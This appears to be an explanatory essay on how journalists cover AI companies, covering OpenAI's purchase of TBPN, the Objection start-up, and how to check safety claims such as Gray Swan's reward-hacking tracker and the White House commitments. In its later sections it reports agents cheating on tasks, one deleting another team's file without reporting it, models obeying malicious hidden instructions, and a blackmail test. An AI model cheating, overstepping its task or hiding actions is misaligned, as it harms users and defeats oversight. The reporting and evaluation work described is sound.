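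Advertising does not explain the price. TBPN earned about $5 million from it in 2025 and expected $30 million in 2026, but OpenAI decided to close the advertising business, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*. The show was also not an obvious way to win over the public, which viewed AI more negatively than positively (46 to 26 percent of voters) in a March 2026 NBC News poll cited by Nolan. TBPN's viewers are mostly founders, investors and executives, who are useful for OpenAI to reach because they buy its products and invest in the industry.

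OpenAI also wanted the people who made the show. Fidji Simo, then its chief executive of applications, told staff that the standard communications playbook "just doesn't apply to us" and that the TBPN team would help with marketing outside the show. In *OpenAI acquires TBPN* (2026), Simo also promised that the hosts would keep choosing their guests and making their own editorial decisions, which she said the agreement explicitly protected. Altman wrote that he did not expect them to "go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

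The best argument that OpenAI will keep its promise is that doing so is in its own interest. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told Semafor that TBPN would be more effective the more independent people understood it to be. The failure of Future.com suggests that he is right. Viewers and guests could leave if the show turned into a daily advertisement.

But the show reports to Lehane, whose job includes defending OpenAI in public. The hosts do marketing for the company they are supposed to cover, and without advertisers they depend on OpenAI for their budget. They were also close to Altman before the sale. Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026) cites Coogan as saying that his first start-up had Altman as an investor and that they met roughly 13 years ago. Because the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell what the independence clause covers or what would happen if OpenAI broke it.

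OpenAI pointed out that large companies have long owned news organisations, including Bloomberg News, which belongs to the financial data company Bloomberg LP. That comparison is less reassuring than OpenAI seems to think. In 2019, when Michael Bloomberg was running for president, the newsroom's editor-in-chief told staff that it would continue its tradition of not investigating him. Bloomberg News can leave out its owner and still cover most of the business world, but a daily technology show can hardly leave out OpenAI.

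Critics doubt that TBPN was very independent before the sale. Futrelle calls its interviews "puffball" and quotes Patrick Redford of the website Defector, who thought the show was already indistinguishable from marketing. If they are right, the sale did not end any critical reporting, because TBPN was never going to publish documents like OpenAI's exit agreements. The sale is more likely to hurt other outlets, because executives who can talk to friendly hosts have less need to give interviews to reporters who have read the system card.

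TBPN has changed little in public since the sale. In November 2026 Everything-PR, a trade site for publicists, still listed the same hosts, the same three hours each weekday and the same reporting line to Lehane. Lehane had told Semafor that OpenAI would help the show reach many more people, but the Television Academy's profile, published after the purchase, still put the audience at 70,000. The profile may have repeated the old figure.

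Nobody seems to have compared how TBPN covered OpenAI before and after the sale. Events from the summer and autumn of 2026 would be good test cases. Researchers could record how much time the hosts gave to the Hugging Face attack and the firing of three safety researchers, and whether they invited any critics. They could compare this with coverage of Anthropic's break-ins, which embarrassed a rival of the show's owner.

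### Complaints and legal threats

A company that dislikes a story can complain to the reporter's editor. Sometimes the complaint is right and the editor corrects a mistake. But complaints also take up an editor's time, and a reporter whose stories draw several of them may get less support for the next difficult story. Most complaints stay private. OpenAI's complaint to NBC News about the funding of a reporter's salary was private until Semafor revealed it.

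Companies can also make reporting more expensive by sending legal letters. A company's lawyer may warn a newsroom before publication that a passage is defamatory, and the newsroom then has to pay its own lawyer to assess the threat. A small outlet may cut a true sentence because it can't afford to defend it. The threat is stronger in England, where libel law favours the person suing more than American law does. Newsrooms and companies seldom publish these letters, so it is hard to tell how often AI companies send them.

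Lawyers can also seek reporters' own material. In 2024 OpenAI asked the court in The New York Times' copyright suit to make the newspaper hand over reporters' notes and interview memos for the articles in dispute. OpenAI said it needed them to establish how much of the work was original. The Times had started the lawsuit, so OpenAI was entitled to defend itself. But the request was unlikely to reassure a source who had spoken to a Times reporter in confidence, especially when AI companies were already trying to identify leakers among their own employees.

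### A start-up that wanted AI to judge the news

In April 2026 the entrepreneur Aron D'Souza launched Objection, a company backed by the investor Peter Thiel that let customers pay to challenge news stories. D'Souza had led the legal strategy behind the wrestler Hulk Hogan's lawsuit against the gossip site Gawker, which had published a sex tape of Hogan. Thiel, whom Gawker had outed as gay in 2007, paid for the lawsuit. It cost about $10 million and bankrupted Gawker, according to Ward-Brennan's *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel*.

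In its launch announcement, Objection called itself "An AI Judge for Investigating Media Claims" and said its process could replace years in court with 72 hours. Objection's *How It Works* describes "a neutral platform for resolving disputes about facts and truth" that does not defer to powerful institutions. The launch announcement was less neutral, with D'Souza saying that the Gawker case had proved journalists were "not immune from accountability" and that Objection "industrializes this process".

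A challenge worked like this:

1. Someone paid to dispute a specific factual statement. Fees ran from $2,000 to $15,000, according to Smith, who covered the launch for the magazine Spear's. The person did not have to be the subject of the story, as Salon (2026) pointed out.
2. Investigators, including former FBI, CIA and National Security Agency staff, gathered evidence for about three days and could earn up to $10,000.
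3. Objection invited the author to respond. Authors could stay silent, but its guide warned that silence "carries reputational consequences".
4. A "jury" of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Google ruled on whether the statement was true.
5. Objection published the ruling with the evidence, and the result changed the author's score on its "Honor Index".

The rulings had no legal force. D'Souza told Smith they would have the same authority as a newspaper article. Critics in Straight Arrow News' *This startup wants AI to police the media* replied that a company cannot appoint itself the arbiter of truth.

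Nolan reported that press-freedom advocates feared the system would deter reporting based on whistleblowers. The system ranked anonymous sources near the bottom of its scale of evidence. Novara Media's *A New Startup Lets Rich People Use AI to Target Journalists* (2026) objected that unnamed sources let reporters expose powerful people without whistleblowers losing their jobs or safety.

The ranking has a reasonable basis, since careful reporters also trust an original document more than an unnamed person's memory. But reporters know who their source is and can judge how that person learned something, which Objection's models could not do. To prove that a source was reliable, a reporter would have had to submit evidence to a company that promised to publish the entire record. A reporter who submitted less to protect the source risked a lower score.

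The Information's report on OpenAI's Astra model shows how this could go wrong. A 72-hour ruling might easily have gone against the story, because the system card that supported it had not yet come out. One of OpenAI's own models would also have been on the jury.

D'Souza's case for Objection was that most people the press gets wrong cannot afford to sue. That is true, and a $2,000 challenge costs far less than a libel case, but it is still a lot of money for most individuals and very little for a company. An AI company could have challenged 50 stories for $100,000, and each challenge would have forced a reporter to spend time answering or accept the consequences of silence. There is no sign that any AI company did this. The disputes mentioned in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* (Parmar, 2026) were about the podcaster Joe Rogan and the Israeli prime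 minister.

Objection took its site down in late May, after about six weeks online. In a notice, it said it was rebuilding "for an epistemic and primary sourced future". D'Souza told Parmar that customers had asked for more complex investigations and would pay much more for them. If Objection returns to serve those customers, it will be even less of a service for people who can't afford a lawyer.

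### Are the companies' complaints fair?

D'Souza also accuses journalists of chasing viral headlines and blending fact with opinion. AI companies similarly complain that reporters misunderstand the technology, rely on people with grudges and frame stories in the most damaging way.

Some stories about the Hugging Face attack and the blackmail test contained technical errors, and experienced reporters make them too. Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) overstated the relative water use of a planned Google data centre in Chile roughly a thousandfold because of a unit error. The blogger Andy Masley spotted the mistake, and Hao acknowledged it. Nolan notes that some early estimates of AI's water use may have been too high, but that the idea that AI uses a lot of water has stuck with the public.

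The major investigations have held up much better. Meta, for example, conceded the central facts about its chatbot rules, and OpenAI conceded those about its exit agreements.

AI companies are right that many of their critics in the press are hostile, but this doesn't discredit everything those critics say. Many of the people who criticise OpenAI in news stories left it on bad terms, work for Anthropic or are suing it. Readers should know this, and they should be more sceptical when such people describe Altman's character than when they provide a contract he signed. The companies also helped create the problem. OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged all former staff from criticising it, even mildly and fairly, so reporters were left with those angry or brave enough to speak anyway.

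The companies' complaints about framing are justified for many headlines, including some on the blackmail test and on unreleased models, but they have much less evidence that the press is hostile overall. The older studies found that industry supplied a large share of the sources, and some common frames help the companies, such as the idea that they are in a race nobody can leave. The companies also damage one another. In a post that Nolan quoted, the OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote that rival labs were burning "huge amounts of the commons on public trust in ai" through lobbying, publicity and lawsuits.

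Companies have a good argument for publishing directly, because a news story may reduce a long document to two sentences. In its post about Musk's lawsuit, for example, OpenAI corrected a misleading quotation in his lawyers' filing. Anthropic's system card also explains the blackmail test better than most headlines about it do.

A company that publishes its whole argument may still hold back evidence against it. OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack left out the warning signs its staff had seen. By the time the company disclosed them five weeks later, most people who had heard of the attack had probably stopped following it.

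## What does rigorous reporting on a safety claim require?

A reporter who relayed OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack would have printed little that was false but missed the worst of what happened. Checking a safety claim properly takes longer than repeating it, but most of the work is ordinary reporting rather than computer science.

### Eight steps

The order matters, because an expert can't say much about a test if the reporter doesn't know how the company ran it.

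1. State the claim so that it could be false. No finding could contradict "we take safety extremely seriously". A claim that a model refused at least 95 percent of requests for help with biological weapons could be wrong, and a reporter can ask the company whether it accepts that wording.
2. Find the primary document, such as the system card, safety framework, contract or research paper. Save a dated copy, because companies revise their web pages.
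3. Learn the test conditions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, including what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the result informed a decision. For most tests a reporter also needs the model version, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts and the way the testers graded them.
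4. Ask what result would have counted against the company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes policies built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help develop a biological weapon. If no score would have delayed the launch, the test may still be informative about the model, but it is weak evidence that the company would have acted on bad news.
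5. Consult experts without a stake. This is hard because many of the people who understand these tests earn money from AI companies. Apollo Research, which evaluates models, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Those are sensible rules, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a stake. A university statistician can often judge the size of a test just as well.
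6. Put the findings to the company. Numbered, specific questions make it easy to see which ones it left unanswered.
7. Publish the uncertainty next to the claim. A caveat in the twentieth paragraph does not help someone who reads only the headline.
8. Return later. The reporter should choose a date when new evidence will exist, such as the next system card. The follow-up can also cover what the company did about an outside test, a question that the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines using public evidence.

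Editors can still check the finished story for fear-mongering, but by then it is usually too late to find out how many times someone ran the test.

### How often do AI agents cheat?

On December 1, 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One part measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. Among 20 models, scores run from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The claim to check is that Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs.

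The tracker is the primary document here, and it differs slightly from the press release. In the release, Gray Swan (2026) gave the lowest rates as 0.7 to 9.5 percent and named "GPT6-Astra" and "GPT-6.1 Sol". But the newest OpenAI reports on the tracker are for GPT-6.2 models, so the release may describe older models or an earlier round of tests. The difference is tiny, but a reporter should ask about it and use the tracker's figure.

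Gray Swan's own researchers wrote the scenarios. They keep the details private so that companies can't train their models on them. That is a good reason, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether each scenario is fair. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an article for the technology site Paktechstan, describes one example. An agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Many readers would call that reckless rather than cheating.

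Other testers define cheating in their own ways. Britain's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute finds cases with an automated monitor, which it warns may miss some, so its figures are lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST says its own figures are a record of what its tool detected "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". A reporter should ask Gray Swan who or what decided that a run counted as cheating, and how often that judgement was wrong.

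The number of runs is harder to determine. The tracker's front page says that each score is an average over 25 scenarios but doesn't say how many runs that involved. Faisal adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times, but not how many variants there were. With one variant per scenario, each model would have made 125 runs, and Astra's 0.8 percent would be a single case of cheating. But every score would then be a multiple of 0.8 percent, and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, scored 1.1 percent. Ten runs per scenario, or 250 per model, would give multiples of 0.4 percent, which doesn't fit 1.1 percent either. A total of 375 runs would fit both scores, with three and four cases of cheating, but so would many larger totals. A reporter would need to look for the total in Gray Swan's methodology or ask the company.

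The total matters because a very low score depends on very few cases. The run counts below are illustrative, not Gray Swan's.

| Runs with cheating | Total runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 0.8% | 0.02% to 4.4% |
| 2 | 250 | 0.8% | 0.1% to 2.9% |
| 20 | 2,500 | 0.8% | 0.5% to 1.2% |

A 95 percent interval is, roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. In the middle row, the model cheated in 2 of 250 runs. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent would cheat two or more times in 250 runs only about 2.5 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 2.9 percent would cheat two or fewer times about as rarely. So the model's true rate might be as low as 1 in 1,000 runs or as high as 1 in 35.

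This calculation is too generous because it treats every run as independent, when five runs of the same variant are nearly the same situation. Suppose a model cheated in 2 of 10 runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Its average would still be 0.8 percent, but a business whose work resembled that one scenario might see cheating a fifth of the time. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, according to Faisal, so a reporter can look for such clusters.

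Faisal also reports one real interval, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1 percent with a range from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. That is about the uncertainty you would expect from 140 independent runs.

The test clearly distinguishes Astra from Gemini 3.8 Flash but can't distinguish it from Sol. Even with 250 runs, a rate of 62.8 percent would have a confidence interval of roughly 57 to 69 percent. By the standard formula, showing reliably that true rates of 0.8 and 1.1 percent differ would take about 16,000 independent runs of each model.

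A different set of tasks can also change the result completely. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety has its own test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did best, cheating 11 percent of the time, and that the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39 percent of the time. Any OpenAI model in that comparison must therefore have scored at least 39 percent, whereas OpenAI's models took the top four places in Gray Swan's ranking. Similar scores on different tests also don't show that two models are equally trustworthy. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's older model o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks, which is almost the same as Astra's score.

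Gray Swan pays for its public tests, controls what it publishes and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and security products to other businesses, so it benefits if customers worry about agents. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. The partnership does not seem to have improved Nvidia's results. In a test of whether models obey malicious instructions hidden in a document, one of Nvidia's models did worst, with attackers eventually succeeding 94.3 percent of the time. A reporter should still ask which of the ranked companies are Gray Swan's customers.

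### What the headline can say

Several outlets went further than the test supports. *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten*, in the Austrian newspaper Heute, said the two worst models cheat in more than half of all tasks, but Gray Swan tested only its own 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* described cheating as lying and promised to name the most honest models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* asked below its headline whether this was the end of reward hacking, although two models had cheated in more than half their runs.

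The headline of iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* also said that open models, which anyone can download and run, fared worst. They did fare worst on hidden instructions, but closed models had the two highest cheating rates. Faisal wrote that Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios. The correct unit is runs, since 0.8 percent of the scenarios would be one fifth of a scenario.

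| Supported by the test | Not supported |
|---|---|
| Astra had the lowest cheating score of 20 models in Gray Swan's test | Astra is the most honest AI |
| Astra and Sol both cheated in about 1 percent of runs | Astra cheats less than Sol |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in about 63 percent of test runs | Google's AI cheats most of the time |
| OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest scores | Their models are safe |

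The third row matters because another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored only 8.0 percent.

Gray Swan argues, in a passage TechRadar quotes, that even low rates of cheating add up because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that got 100 chances a day and cheated on 0.8 percent of them would cheat about 24 times a month. Nobody has measured how many chances agents actually get, so a story can use this calculation only if it makes clear that the figure of 100 is an assumption.

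A short news item could still be accurate. It could say that in a security company's tests, the best agents cheated in about 1 percent of runs and the worst in more than 60 percent. It could add that the company wrote the tests and sells services to AI developers, and that the results are too uncertain to rank the best models. It should also carry a date, because Gray Swan was logging changes to the tracker the day after its launch.

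### Did the companies keep their White House promises?

A reporter checking a company's promise first has to decide what would count as keeping it. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI safety from 15 companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting what models can and cannot do. The government created no way to monitor whether the companies complied.

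In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 companies on each one, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored everything separately, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

Their method shows how to make a vague claim checkable. The companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", which could mean almost anything. The researchers looked for a named team and for documents showing that the company gave it adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met that standard.

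OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3 percent), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13.3 percent). The average was 53 percent. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. It would therefore be wrong to report that the companies broke almost half their promises. A fair headline would say that they had publicly documented only about half of what they promised.

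Some points were also very easy to earn. Half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they automatically got all four points for labelling AI-generated media. Those points were worth 13.3 percentage points, the same as Apple's total score. Every indicator counts equally, so a company earns as much for reporting what its model can do, which is good advertising, as for running a programme to catch spies.

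The paper gives two different average scores for protecting model weights, 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results section, and a reporter could use arithmetic to check them. With three indicators for each of 16 companies, there were 48 possible points. According to the paper, 11 companies scored zero and none scored more than two points, so the other five could have earned at most 10 points between them, or 20.8 percent. That rules out 22.9 percent, but 17 percent fits because it is 8 points. A reporter should still ask the researchers to confirm this before printing it.

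### Updating the score

A reporter could start an update from the scores, reasons and references that Wang and colleagues published. Before looking for new evidence, two people should re-score some of the old evidence. The original scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, or about seven per company. They agreed on the other 75.6 percent, but two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement is roughly 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, well below the 0.80 that Vicsek and colleagues' newspaper coders generally exceeded. A stricter scorer could easily be the cause if a company's score moved by two or three points between 2024 and 2026.

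The reporter would then look for new disclosures and lapsed ones. OpenAI missed a point in 2024 because the researchers found no adequate evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. If OpenAI has since described one publicly, its score would rise from 25 points to 26, or 86.7 percent. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and gave it a new mission, so the reporter would have to check what the consortium still does.

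An update should also add a separate column for evidence that a company acted against its promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations. In 2025, Horwitz revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta would still keep its point under the original scoring rules, because the researchers ignored leaks and press reports and gave credit for good steps even when a company also did the opposite. It would be better to leave those rules unchanged, since changing them would make the two years' scores impossible to compare.

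Reporters can also ask the companies about each missing point. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had met the commitments, and six replied, according to Wang and colleagues. Such answers might reveal programmes that the companies had never described publicly, though they would not change a score based on published evidence.

By late 2026, the 2023 promises mattered less than the more specific commitments in companies' safety frameworks. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares what companies say with how they behave more broadly. It concludes that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. These are the judgements of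 reviewers chosen by a campaign group, so a reporter should present them as opinion and check the examples behind them.

### What journalists' guides teach

The best-known guide for reporters, Kapoor and Narayanan's *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022), predates ChatGPT. It lists common ways in which news stories mislead readers about AI. The two Princeton computer scientists had analysed more than 50 articles from major publications (*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*) and found reporters repeating publicity material, treating company spokespeople as neutral and playing down the limits of the technology. They also warned against printing performance figures without saying how uncertain the figures are, advice that would have helped with coverage of the Gray Swan tracker.

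Some of the list is out of date. Its first pitfall is describing AI as acting without human supervision, or implying that it soon might. Avoiding this made sense in stories about homework-marking software in 2022, but it would have ruled out an accurate account of the attack on Hugging Face. The list is also about ways to exaggerate what AI can do, so a story that understated a danger, or repeated a company's assurance that its model was safe, could avoid most of the eighteen pitfalls.

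Later guides added more questions about who benefits and who gets hurt. Garance Burke, who helped write the Associated Press's guidance, told the Reuters Institute that reporters should ask how a tool works, where people use it, how well it performs and who makes money from it. In a guide for the Columbia Journalism Review, Kapoor, Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen advise reporters to question a company's data and look into its labour practices, according to a summary by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for journalism teachers, reprints the eighteen pitfalls and has a module on malicious uses.

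The Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that funds journalism, has trained reporters since 2024 through its AI Spotlight Series. Karen Hao helped design the series, which has separate courses for general reporters, specialists and editors. The center also funds investigations of how governments and companies use algorithms on people.

Most of this advice suits a tool that a school, employer or police force has already bought, such as COMPAS. Reporters who cover frontier AI companies also need to know how to read a 120-page system card in a day, check whether a test result depends on the safeguards being switched off, assess a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, and protect sources from an employer with skilled security staff. No widely used guide seems to cover all of this.

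### What a newsroom has to supply

Someone in the newsroom has to understand the tests, though not necessarily the reporter. A data journalist can calculate a confidence interval, and a statistician can review a draft in an afternoon. It is harder to find someone who can tell whether a test measured what the company says it measured. Newsrooms that cover AI regularly should probably build a list of such people, noting who pays them, before a big story breaks.

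The time needed varies widely. A reporter could ask Gray Swan the main questions about its tracker in a day. Re-scoring the White House commitments would take much longer. If two people each spent 15 minutes on each of the 480 scores, the work would take 240 hours in total, or six working weeks for one person. Scoring only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would cut that to 45 hours. An investigation that depends on insiders can't be shortened in the same way, because people may take months to decide whether to talk.

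Near the end of the reporting process, a media lawyer reviews the draft against the reporter's notes and documents to judge whether the newsroom could prove each damaging statement. The newsroom could easily defend writing that OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, because the company reported this itself. It would need much better evidence to write that the staff did not care. The lawyer should also see any leaked material early. American courts have generally protected journalists who publish important information that a source obtained improperly, but not journalists who took part in obtaining it.

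Follow-up is the part of rigorous reporting that newsrooms most often skip. Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, said in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that AI coverage lacks it. Reporters cover a product's launch, but by the time anyone can tell whether it worked, they have usually moved on to the next one. Porto blames the speed of announcements, an industry that rewards novelty, and newsrooms too short of money for deeper reporting. Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news at Oxford, told Straight Arrow that reporters also tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny.

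Checking a safety claim later need not take much work. For example, Anthropic promised in October 2026 to revise its draft AI bill, so a reporter could ask for the new text every month. A newsroom could also keep a public table of promises, with the date of each one, the evidence so far and the date of the next check. Updating the table would give an editor something new to publish even when the company had done nothing.

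### What reporters cannot settle from outside

Reporters won't be able to verify some safety claims, however carefully they work. Without the companies' logs, outsiders can't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. They also can't test unreleased models or be sure that a model behaves the same way when it does not recognise a test. And they can't evaluate a design they don't know about, as with the technique in Astra.

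AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 under former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has defined four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. It argues that a credible audit requires deep, secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Reporters don't have that access, so they should not present a few hundred conversations with a chatbot as an audit.

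Quoting an evaluator who has access only partly solves the problem. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that people question the state of the science and the independence of the evaluators. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's arrangements with evaluators will lead to meaningful oversight. A reporter can at least find out what an evaluator was allowed to see, who paid for the work and whether the company could remove anything before publication.

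Reporters can often establish what a company knew even when they can't determine how dangerous its model is. In July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI could have calculated how likely its agents were to attack another company, but one document from a well-placed source could have proved that staff had seen the warning signs.
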